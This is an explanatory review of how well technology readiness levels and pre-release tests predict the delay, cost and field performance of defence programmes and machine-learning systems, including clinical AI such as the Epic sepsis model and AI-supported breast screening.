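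Dubos and colleagues also used averages, weighting each component's level by its share of the budget and rounding the result down. A programme that spent 95 percent of its money on parts at level 8 and 5 percent on a part at level 2 would be at level 7 by this method, but at level 2 under the minimum rule.

Dubos and colleagues suggest using the results to set schedule margins. A programme that starts at level 6 would need to add at least 30 percent to its estimated schedule for an even chance of finishing on time. Adding 43 percent raises the chance to 80 percent, and adding 56 percent raises it to 95 percent. These figures assume that slippage follows a bell curve, which the researchers acknowledge their data can't confirm.

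### Weapons entering full development

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, studied weapons in engineering and manufacturing development, the phase after Milestone B. Weapons that entered this phase at technology readiness level 7 or higher were less likely to fall behind schedule, but technology maturity had no relation to changes in cost. Design maturity, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both schedule and cost changes.

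Fast (2014), in *Effectiveness of Competitive Prototyping and Preliminary Design Review Prior to Milestone B*, found nearly the reverse. Of 89 major programmes in the Pentagon's 2011 reports, a GAO survey had identified 33 that showed level 6 on prototypes and held an early design review. These programmes had a unit cost below their original estimate more often than the other 56, but they did not have fewer schedule breaches (delays of six months or more past the agreed limit). The 2012 reports gave similar results.

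Fast's comparison is imprecise because some of the other 56 programmes may also have used prototypes or reached level 6. A seven-month delay also counts the same as a seven-year one, and the cause of a breach may have nothing to do with technology. An Army communications network breached its schedule after a budget cut, and a Navy helicopter did because minehunting equipment for a different ship was three years late.

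Copeland, Holzer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of System Prototype Demonstrations on Weapon Systems*, compared 70 major programmes that demonstrated a prototype before full development with 47 that did not. From 2006 to 2011, costs grew by an average of 7.8 percent in programmes with prototypes and 17.6 percent in those without. Copeland and colleagues call this a reduction of up to 125 percent because they divided the gap by the smaller figure, but the correct reduction is 56 percent. Programmes with prototypes also took about nine years from their start to first use, compared with eleven for those without. But the two groups had about the same cost growth since the first full estimate and about the same percentage delay.

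Copeland and colleagues also report that cost growth since the first full estimate averaged 26.2 percent for programmes that entered full development before July 2001, and 3.6 percent for later ones. They link the improvement to the Pentagon's adoption of readiness levels that year. However, they measured costs only up to 2011, so the older programmes had at least ten years to overrun, while some of the newer ones had only two or three.

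### Air Force research programmes

Ritschel and colleagues studied smaller projects at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which develops technologies that later programmes may use. They kept 43 of 165 projects after dropping 64 for missing cost details, 10 because too few came from the same part of the laboratory, and 48 because they were less than 92.5 percent complete. They concluded that mature technology is associated with less schedule growth but more above-average cost growth.

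Both findings are fragile. Ritschel and colleagues ran about 178 tests, 77 of which compared readiness with schedule growth, cost growth or contract value. Twelve of the 77 were significant at the 10 percent level, but the researchers rejected seven of those as invalid. The other five were significant at the 5 percent level. If readiness were unrelated to all three measures, about four of the 77 tests would still reach that level by chance.

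Three of the five findings concern contract size, which isn't a measure of success. The finding on cost growth depends on five programmes at levels 6 and 7. The team rejected seven results as invalid because their test requires an expected count of at least five in every cell of a table. The cost finding breaks the same rule, because five programmes split between high and low cost growth can't give an expected count of five in both cells.

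The paper's largest reported effect is an odds ratio of 14.5, meaning that programmes at levels 6 and 7 had 14.5 times the odds of having a contract worth over $3 million. The odds are the number of programmes with such a contract divided by the number without one. If 4 out of 5 mature programmes and 8 out of 38 others had such contracts, for example, the ratio would be 15. If one of those four contracts were instead worth $3 million or less, the ratio would be 5.6. The paper's other odds ratio, 9.7, compares contracts with small businesses to other contracts and doesn't involve readiness.

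A further problem is that Ritschel and colleagues used each programme's last reported level, not its level at the start, for the finding on schedules. A rating given near the end of a programme can't forecast how the programme will go. Cost growth could even cause high ratings, since a laboratory may raise a promising technology's level by spending extra money on it.

### Models of time and cost

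El-Khoury and Kenley reviewed models that forecast cost and time from readiness levels. They argue that a readiness level shows what a technology has achieved, not how hard the remaining work will be, so they think levels are better for forecasting how likely a cost overrun is than how large it will be.

They also used data on 19 aeronautics technologies at NASA to estimate how uncertain the remaining development time is at each level. The standard deviation was more than 10 years at level 5 and 5.6 years at level 6, which they take as support for GAO's advice to wait for mature technology. However, almost all of this drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, an aircraft whose rotors swivel for take-off and forward flight. It took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 at level 6.

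Technologies that moved quickly through the early levels tended to keep moving quickly up to level 5. After level 6, their early speed was almost unrelated to how long each step took. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because researchers often hand a technology over at that point to the engineers who build the product.

Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, use past ratings to simulate when a new US modernisation programme might produce its first weapon. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons rates each of the 30 to 50 major components in such a programme, and they calculate from its records how long components usually took to reach each level. They warn that the agency's contractors haven't always assigned levels consistently. The levels also leave out risks such as supply problems, staff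 shortages and changed requirements.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it used as readiness | Delay when readiness was high | Cost growth when readiness was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Level at the start | Lower | Lower |
| Dubos and colleagues | Average level at the start | Lower | Not studied |
| Katz and colleagues | Level 7 or above at the start of full development | Less likely | No relation |
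| Fast | Level 6 and an early design review | No fewer breaches | More often below the estimate |
| Copeland and colleagues | A prototype before full development | About the same | Lower in 2006–2011, the same since the first estimate |
| Ritschel and colleagues | Last reported level, or level 6 to 7 | Lower | Higher |

One reason for the disagreement is that cost growth depends on the original estimate as well as on the programme. Suppose two identical weapons each end up costing $150 million. One programme estimated $100 million before building a prototype, so its cost grew by 50 percent. The other estimated $140 million after building one, so its cost grew by 7 percent. The prototype improved the estimate but saved no money. In Fast's data, the original estimates came after any prototypes and early reviews, so part of the apparent benefit may come from better estimates rather than lower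 costs.

Another reason is that officials let programmes in partly because of their ratings. According to GAO, managers sometimes accept a lower level when the schedule and resources are generous enough for the technology to mature. Suppose half of all programmes have strong teams, and the chance of an overrun is as follows:

| | Strong team | Weak team |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 | 20 percent | 40 percent |
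| Level 5 | 40 percent | 80 percent |

If officials approved every programme, 30 percent of those at level 7 and 60 percent of those at level 5 would overrun. If they approved level 5 programmes only when the team was strong, 40 percent of the approved level 5 programmes would overrun. A study of approved programmes would then find a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 30, even though readiness mattered as much as before.

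The comparison is harder still because few programmes have entered full development with a technology below level 6 since the 2006 law behind that threshold. Copeland and colleagues found 25 such programmes among 112, all of which entered before the law. Copeland and colleagues also inferred from the rules that any programme that had formally assessed its critical technologies had reached level 6, so their data can't show whether a programme actually met the standard.

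Managers who rate generously to win approval weaken the link between ratings and outcomes, though ratings made in hindsight tend to strengthen it. Because public reports often give no rating, Kamp and Malalla (2019), in *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, estimated levels for 48 programmes from the tests and milestones each had completed. Under this method, a programme that is late in reaching a milestone has a low level because it is late, so the level is not an independent predictor of delay.

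Failed programmes are often missing from the data. Kamp and Malalla excluded cancelled programmes, and the NASA technologies that El-Khoury and Kenley used had all reached level 6 or 9. If 12 of 20 immature programmes run badly late and the government cancels six of those 12, the share that are badly late falls from 60 percent to 43 percent, or six of the remaining 14.

Good management may also explain part of the pattern. In GAO's successful cases, research organisations kept control of a technology until it was ready, and product managers could refuse it. The Jaguar team, for example, turned down a night-vision system that had reached level 8 because it cost too much. According to Kamp and Malalla, a 2014 study by Bailey and colleagues found that the engineering work behind a readiness assessment predicted quality and programme performance, but the assessment itself did not. If that is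 right, raising a technology's rating without doing more testing would not help.

Together, the studies make it likely that programmes built on immature technology run later, but the evidence on cost is too mixed to support a conclusion. None of the studies is strong enough to show how much delay a particular programme can avoid by waiting for its technology to reach the next readiness level.

### What applies to machine learning

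The warning about delay probably applies to machine learning too. A company that promises a launch date for a doorbell before the doorbell's model works in the dark takes the same kind of risk as an army that designs a helicopter around an unproven sensor. The finding that early speed doesn't predict later speed may also apply, because MLTRL also has a handover from researchers to product staff at level 5.

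These percentages do not transfer to machine-learning systems. The programmes that Copeland and colleagues studied took around ten years to reach first use, whereas some AI companies release a new version of a model every two months. Outcomes may also differ by kind of technology. Ritschel and colleagues found that aerospace projects were more likely to rise in readiness level than projects on human performance, and suggested that hardware tests give clearer results.

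Metcalf and colleagues' method is easier to adapt, since it needs only an organisation's own records. Lavin and colleagues already recommend that organisations analyse how long projects spend at each level. But Metcalf and colleagues assume that components move through the levels in order, whereas MLTRL uses switchbacks to return them to earlier levels. A team using the method would have to count repeated visits to a level and keep records of abandoned projects.

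None of these studies measures whether a finished product keeps working. A doorbell launched on time and within budget would count as a success even if it missed half its visitors the following winter. To find out whether a readiness level predicts such failures, researchers would have to record the level before release, then measure the product's accuracy in use for months afterwards, including for products that their makers withdrew.

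## Reviews that assign levels to AI systems

Medical researchers have assigned readiness levels to more than 1,500 published studies of AI, reviewing one specialty at a time, such as intensive care. Researchers at the European Commission instead rated whole technologies, including machine translation and self-driving cars. Enough time has passed to compare those ratings with how the technologies developed.

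### A scale for clinical models

Two of the medical reviews use a nine-level scale that Fleuren and colleagues published in 2020 for machine learning in intensive care. It keeps NASA's numbering but ties each level to a stage of clinical research.

| Level | Stage | Example: a model that warns of kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem identification | Doctors report that they often recognise kidney failure too late |
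| 2 | Proposed solution | A team suggests predicting it from routine blood tests |
| 3 | Prototyping | The team builds a first rough model |
| 4 | Development | The team trains and tests the model on one hospital's records |
| 5 | Validation | The team tests it on another hospital's records |
| 6 | Real-time testing | The model runs on current patients, but staff do not see its warnings |
| 7 | Workflow implementation | Nurses see the warnings, and the team studies whether they can use them |
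| 8 | Clinical outcome evaluation | The team measures whether patients do better |
| 9 | Integration | The hospital uses the model in routine care |

A team can reach level 5 using only stored records. Level 6 is a shadow deployment, which comes two levels later in MLTRL. Level 8 requires evidence about patients, which neither NASA's scale nor MLTRL requires.

### Intensive care, 2020 to 2024

Berkhout and colleagues applied this scale to 1,263 intensive-care studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. An earlier review had found 494 from all previous years. They placed 936 of the new studies (74 percent) at level 4 or below and 302 (24 percent) at level 5. Only 25 studies (2 percent) ran a model in a clinical setting. Five of these did not show staff the results (level 6), five tested whether the model was feasible to use (level 7), and 15 measured its effectiveness (level 8). None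 reached level 9.

The share of studies at level 5 rose from 14 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in the first half of 2024. It barely changed between 2021 and 2023, at about 24 and 25 percent, calculated from the yearly counts. The share above level 5 rose from 1 percent to 3 percent.

Level 5 is also a smaller achievement than it sounds. Of the 1,215 studies that developed a model, 46 percent used a version of MIMIC, a public collection of records from one Boston hospital, and 6 percent used eICU, a public collection from many US hospitals. Another 37 percent used their own hospital's data. A team can meet the requirement for level 5 by training on MIMIC and testing on eICU, without working with a hospital. When hundreds of teams use the same records, some results will look good by chance, just as a test set becomes less reliable when one team keeps reusing it.

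Berkhout and colleagues also judged the risk of bias, meaning the risk that a study's methods made its results misleading. Among the 1,103 studies they could assess with a standard checklist, only 11 percent had a low risk, compared with 12 percent before July 2020. The share with a high risk fell from 81 to 53 percent, but the share with an unclear risk rose from 7 to 37 percent because many newer papers did not describe their methods well enough to judge.

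Studies at higher levels had somewhat better methods. From 2021 to 2024, 17 percent of level 5 studies had a low risk of bias, compared with 9 percent of studies below level 5. Most level 5 studies still had a high or unclear risk. A study can reach level 5 by testing its model on outside data, even if the testing is done poorly.

None of the 25 studies above level 5, whose models had reached the bedside, predicted whether patients would die, but a third of the studies at level 5 or below did. One likely reason is that deaths are easy to find in stored records, but doctors cannot tell from a predicted risk of death what to do. Thirteen of the 25 analysed images or video, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the others. China produced 30 percent of the studies at level 5 or below but only one of the 25 above it, while the United States produced 24 percent of the lower group and nine of the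 25.

Thirty studies tested generative AI, all using language models. Of these, 16 were at level 3 or 4 and 14 were at level 5. None had put a language model into clinical use. These figures soon became outdated because US hospitals were rapidly adopting generative AI.

### Newer counts in other specialties

In *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems for Automating Medical History*, Siira, Johansson and Nygren (2025) used Fleuren's scale to rate 82 studies of software that takes a patient's medical history or does triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care). Their search ended in September 2022. They rated 58 studies at levels 3 and 4, 18 at level 5, and six higher, including two at level 9.

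Reviewers assign levels by the kind of test a study reports, whatever the result, so the studies at the top of this list did not necessarily describe successes. One level 9 study looked at how emergency nurses adapted to a triage tool, and the other at who used a health system's symptom-checking chatbot and how urgent their problems were. The level 8 study evaluated a program that took histories and suggested diagnoses in an outpatient department. Its accuracy was limited for patients with complicated problems, such as older people, and some doctors did not accept its diagnoses.

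*Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* (Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz, 2026) placed all 46 studies it reviewed at levels 3 to 5, most at level 3. This count is unreliable because the review contradicts itself. It states that no study reported validation at several sites, yet credits one with validating its models across several Iranian hospitals. It also states that no model had gone beyond tests on past records, yet describes a Finnish one as working in a live clinical data environment, which would normally put it above level 5. Even if the count is right, finding none of 46 studies above level 5 is compatible with a true share of up to 6 percent, three times the figure for intensive care.

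The review with the most recent literature search covers deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Souei, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, rated 239 studies from 2000 to April 2025. About two thirds were at level 4, 19 at level 5, 14 at level 6, and none higher. Two reviewers rated each study independently and chose the lower level when the evidence was unclear. Studies of people had a median of 20 participants, and only six of the 239 papers discussed how to update or monitor a model over time.

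| Field | Review | Search ended | Studies rated | Above level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and history taking | Siira and colleagues | September 2022 | 82 | 6 (7 percent) |
| Intensive care | Berkhout and colleagues | June 2024 | 1,263 | 25 (2 percent) |
| Deaths around birth | Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz | December 2024 | 46 | 0 |
| Deep brain stimulation | Souei and colleagues | April 2025 | 239 | 14 (6 percent) |

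These percentages cannot be used to rank the fields, because the reviews used different scales. Souei and colleagues adapted theirs from MLTRL so that a shadow deployment counts as level 5, but it would be level 6 on Fleuren's scale and level 8 in MLTRL itself. Souei's level 5 also doesn't require external data. Only 14 of the 239 studies in that review had any external validation, so at least 19 of the 33 studies at levels 5 and 6 had none.

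External validation matters because results often get worse on outside data. In the deep brain stimulation studies, models that predicted patient outcomes had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 on their developers' data and 0.76 to 0.77 on outside data. Models that chose which electrode contact to use held up much better, with an accuracy of 96 to 100 percent in an outside group of 51 patients. Two models rated level 4 can therefore have very different prospects at level 5.

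### What a count of papers can show

The counts support the conclusion that most published models are never tried on live patients. They may exaggerate the problem, though, because AI research is growing and a live test takes time to organise. Gutiérrez Jiménez and Márquez Díaz estimate that moving one model from level 5 to level 7 would take a two-to-three-year programme.

Suppose a tenth of all models reach a live test, four years after their first paper. Intensive-care studies at levels 3 to 5 increased from 242 in 2021 to 367 in 2023, or about 23 percent a year. Each year's live tests would come from the smaller number of models developed four years earlier, so compared with the current year's development papers they would amount to only

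$$\frac{0.10}{1.23^4} \approx 4.4 \text{ percent}.$$

Growth of this kind cannot explain why there are so few published live tests of intensive-care models. Even if all 25 live studies had tested models in the 494 papers from before July 2020, only about one in 20 of those papers would have led to a published live test by June 2024.

But reviewers rate papers, so they can miss products that hospitals use but nobody has written a paper about. Researchers could find no registered trial for most of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised. A count of zero at level 9 means only that the search found no qualifying study of routine use; intensive-care units may still have been using AI. Berkhout and colleagues also left out systems designed for use beyond intensive care, including a hospital-wide warning system that had already been through a randomised trial.

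Souei and colleagues warn that their own levels may be too low for a similar reason. They rated each study only on what it reported, and a later clinical trial may not mention AI prominently enough to turn up in a search.

Journal policies can also change how many systems reviews find at each level. *The Need for Demonstrated Clinical Translational Evidence in Submissions* (Boyle, Forner-Cordero and colleagues, 2026), an editorial in a medical engineering journal, asks authors to state a readiness level and invites papers from levels 5 to 9. If other journals did the same, the average level of published work would rise even if no model made progress, and authors would have a reason to rate their own work at 5 or more. The editorial also invites reports of systems that did well in the laboratory but failed in the clinic, which would make future reviews more useful by recording failures that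 otherwise go unpublished.

Reviewers rate each study once, which is the most serious obstacle to learning whether ratings predict success. Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow individual models from one level to the next, so their data cannot show whether models that passed a careful level 5 test did better at level 8 than models that skipped it. To find out, someone would have to list the models in the 302 level 5 studies and look up what became of each.

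### Checking the Commission's charts

The journal article *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021) presents the Commission's first charts of readiness against generality as an aid to short-term and medium-term forecasting. The table compares the 2022 ratings by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with the state of the technology in late 2026. Its verdicts distinguish ratings that were too low in 2022 from those that were reasonable then but soon out of date.

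| Technology | What it has to do | Rating in 2022 | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Answer spoken questions on many subjects | 7 to 9 | In mass use | Right |
| | Converse on anything, learn the user's habits, anticipate needs | 1 to 3 | Conversation in mass use, anticipation less developed | Soon out of date |
| Multimodal models | Handle language tasks | High | In mass use | Right |
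| | Handle images, sound and other inputs | 3 to 5 | Images and sound in mass use | Soon out of date |
| | Reason and use common sense | 1 to 3 | In daily use for programming | Soon out of date |
| Machine translation | Translate restricted subjects well, with no human help | 1 to 3 | In wide use | Too low |
| | Translate any subject well, with no human help | 1 | Fluent on most subjects, though many publishers still use people for literature | Probably too low |
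| Self-driving cars | Drive, with a person ready to take over | 5 to 9 | Available in a few models | Right |
| | Drive with nobody ready to take over, in set conditions | 4 to 7, usually 5 | Paid driverless taxis in several US cities | Too low |
| | Drive wherever a typical driver could | Up to 4 | Not available | Right |

The first of these errors concerns virtual assistants. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put assistants that answer spoken questions on many subjects at about levels 1 to 3 in the 1990s, 3 to 7 in the 2000s and 7 to 9 in the 2010s. If open-ended assistants had moved at the same speed from levels 1 to 3 in 2020, they would have reached levels 7 to 9 around 2040. Hundreds of millions of people were using open-ended chat assistants well before the end of 2026. The researchers did not make this extrapolation and, to their credit, suggested that heavy investment might speed up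 progress.

The breadth axis was also too short. The team did not expect even the most general assistant to reason through complex problems or make sophisticated decisions, and assigned those jobs to separate technologies such as expert systems and planning. By 2026 people were giving general assistants that kind of work. For example, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed tens of thousands of coding tasks from its own staff's daily use of earlier models.

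The top level for multimodal models covers too much. It includes physics, cause and effect, and understanding what other people think. A model can be dependable at one of these and poor at another, so no single number could describe its abilities well. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected progress on reasoning only in the longer term, and this forecast was also too slow.

For machine translation, the axis mixed breadth with quality, since the fourth step covers fewer subjects than the third but to a higher standard. The team did not define high quality, and the sources it cited for its doubts were old, including one from 1964 and one from 2006. Canada's weather service used the METEO program to translate its forecasts for two decades from the early 1980s, with light human correction. That is close to the fourth step, so a rating of 1 to 3 looks too low even in 2022.

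Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated the fourth level of driving automation too low. They wrote that no commercial system at this level existed because no country had the laws to support one, but on the next page they described Waymo's driverless taxis, which had been open to the public around Phoenix since late 2020. Their method was to rate the best system in the world, which would have given a readiness level at or near 9, but they generalised over many systems, most of them still under test. They also used missing laws to justify the low rating, after saying that regulatory delays were outside the scope of their ratings.

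The rating of TRL 5 to 9 for cars that need a person ready to take over was right, but it covers five of the scale's nine levels, so it was unlikely to be wrong.

The team's rule that a steep drop means a long wait and a gentle slope means smoother progress predicted poorly for these four charts. Virtual assistants and machine translation had steep drops, but products got past them within a few years. Self-driving cars had a gentle slope, but driverless service has spread slowly, city by city. This is probably because one advance, large language models, improved assistants, translation and multimodal systems at the same time, while the charts treated them as separate technologies. The four charts therefore count as only about two independent cases out of the 16 technologies in the report, too few to reject the rule.

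Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that large companies can take a new technique from a low readiness level to a working product in under a year, citing Google's use of the language model BERT in its search engine.

They also suggest basing future ratings on benchmark scores, which would have required them to define a high-quality translation. They would set the pass mark at around 99 percent, because a system that scores 70 percent may fail on a whole group of cases, such as blurred photographs. They still see a danger that developers will tune a system to the benchmark, so that it reaches level 7 on paper but never reaches level 9.

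## Trials and field results of systems that had passed earlier tests

Some machine-learning systems have both pre-release test results and measured outcomes in use. Comparing the two shows how well early tests predict later results, even for systems that were never assigned a readiness level. The outcomes come from online experiments such as A/B tests, follow-up studies by outside researchers, and randomised trials of people working with and without the system.

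### Offline gains and business results

*150 successful machine learning models* (2019), an early comparison of offline and business results from the travel site Booking.com, reviewed about 150 applications built by dozens of teams. The company had validated them in randomised experiments with customers, according to the abstract of an MLOps Community talk on the work. When new models replaced old ones, gains in offline score had almost no correlation with gains in business results (about −0.1).

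One likely reason is that the offline score often measures a stand-in for what the company wants. A model can get better at predicting which hotels people click on without increasing bookings. But the sample contained only successful models, which would hide most of the value of offline scores if they mainly separate models that work from models that fail.

### Twenty coding models with two sets of scores

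GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft replaced three specialised models with one. The team first merged two of the models, then added the third. They tested 20 candidates in complete online experiments, each against the version then in production, and compared the results with scores on five offline benchmarks.

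| Offline measure | Outcome in use | Correlation, first phase | Correlation, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on replayed editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at completing code | Suggested characters still in place after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

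None of these correlations was statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of pairs tested. Higher scores on the replayed sessions went with more dismissals as well as more acceptances, so the scores seem to partly reflect how often a model made suggestions. The acceptance ratio looks more promising because its correlation was in the expected direction in both phases.

The sample was too small to settle the matter. With ten experiments, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even on its own. The team also chose candidates for live testing partly on their offline results, which narrows the range of scores. If the correlation among all possible candidates is $r$, and this selection shrinks the spread of offline scores to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the correlation among the survivors is

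$$r' = \frac{u r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $u = 0.5$, the correlation among released models is 0.44, and ten experiments would probably be too few to detect it. A test can therefore be good at weeding out bad models even if the correlation among released models is weak.

Two experiments tested the final model, the first on its own and the second with four changes to the editor. In the first, users dismissed 12 percent more suggestions than before and kept 13 percent fewer suggested characters after 30 seconds. In the second, they dismissed 10 percent fewer suggestions, and the drop in kept characters was no longer significant. One of the editor changes, which stopped it from showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it, cut dismissals by 22 percent with the model held fixed. A benchmark that scored only the model would have given the same result in both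 experiments.

The 10 percent improvement is uncertain. It is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 12 outcomes the team reported, and the team used the same experiment to choose the model, which tends to overstate the chosen model's improvement. The evidence that suggestions appeared about 11 percent sooner is much stronger. The team also surveyed about 200 heavy users, and 25 replied. Of those, 22 had noticed no difference in quality and three thought it had improved.

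### When live experiments mislead

An A/B test can pick the wrong version more often than an evaluation on stored data, according to Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*. The A/B test tries each version on different users, so luck affects the two estimates separately. An offline evaluation tries both on the same data, and an easy batch helps both alike. The variance of the estimated gap between versions A and B is

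$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A - \hat B) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat A) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat A, \hat B).$$

Suppose one of two versions of a system is better by one point. An A/B test that estimates each version with a standard error of 1 point picks the wrong one 24 percent of the time. An offline evaluation with a larger standard error of 1.5 points picks the wrong one only 15 percent of the time if its two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. This advantage disappears if the stored data are biased, for example because they don't include users' reactions to what the new version would have shown them.

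Companies can also learn which offline measures to trust without building dozens of models. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) uses one recommendation model with an adjustable balance between its goals. The team randomly splits live traffic between several settings and fits a regression to find which offline measures are associated with better results. The findings may not hold for a different kind of model.

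Tracking only user behavior in a live system can miss a drop in quality. *SAGE* (2026), which covers quality checks on a job-search service, reports an incident in which search quality fell. An automated judge of relevance recorded a 40 percent worsening in a week, but the ratio of jobs users dismissed to jobs they applied for barely changed.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had properly tested it.

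*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 1,709 (67 percent) of the 2,552 who had sepsis. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time.

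Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. They did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, but a hospital that bought the model because of its score was getting a good predictor of billing codes rather than of clinically meaningful sepsis.

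Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked it over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score.

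| Health system | AUROC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases the model could not score in time | Share of all cases flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13 percent | 30 percent | 42 percent |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 26 percent | 15 percent | 51 percent |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 25 percent | 10 percent | 54 percent |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 48 percent |

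This time the developer's figures held up. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and the results in use ranged from just below that to well above it. The four systems kept the old version running silently, which allowed a fair comparison on the same patients. The old version scored only 0.65 to 0.84.

The last two columns of the table show what the AUROC does not measure. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model catches 60 percent of the remaining cases, it catches at most 42 percent of all cases.

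The score also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per rating. The model rates each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the second version an AUROC of 0.86 when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when every rating counts. Under the per-patient method, one high rating at any time in a long stay can improve the score, but nurses have to respond to alerts as they arrive. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

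They did not study whether the alert saves lives. Their labels are also somewhat circular, because an alert may lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that help define a sepsis case. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the circularity probably had little effect.

Field results do not necessarily change what hospitals do. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

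### Breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI assistance for clinicians, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks suspicious areas in images. The largest breast-screening trial, Sweden's MASAI, compared ordinary Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored the images, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them.

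Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main outcome in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They randomised 105,934 women and counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. The cancer counts in the table were calculated from their published rates.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
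| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the outcome as a 12 percent reduction, but the data do not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

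Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. It rose mostly because screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the extra cancers must be tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads only to needless treatment in the second. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

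Even so, this is a favourable result, since radiologists did much less reading and the women were no worse off on the main measure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reported favourable results from routine use in Germany, where radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the women may explain some of that gap.

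Tests on stored images alone gave a less certain forecast of performance in use. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of software working without a radiologist and finds an average AUROC of about 0.89, but predicts that the figure in a new screening programme could fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It warns that the only randomised evidence of higher cancer detection comes from one country and one product.

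MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent for version 1.7. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. A clinic that buys the current version can reasonably expect it to do at least as well as the one in the trial, but the trial did not test it.

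### People using language models

Language models have performed worse in some trials where people had to work with them. Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source the participant would normally use. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. Participants often left out details and had to choose among several possibilities the models offered. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure.

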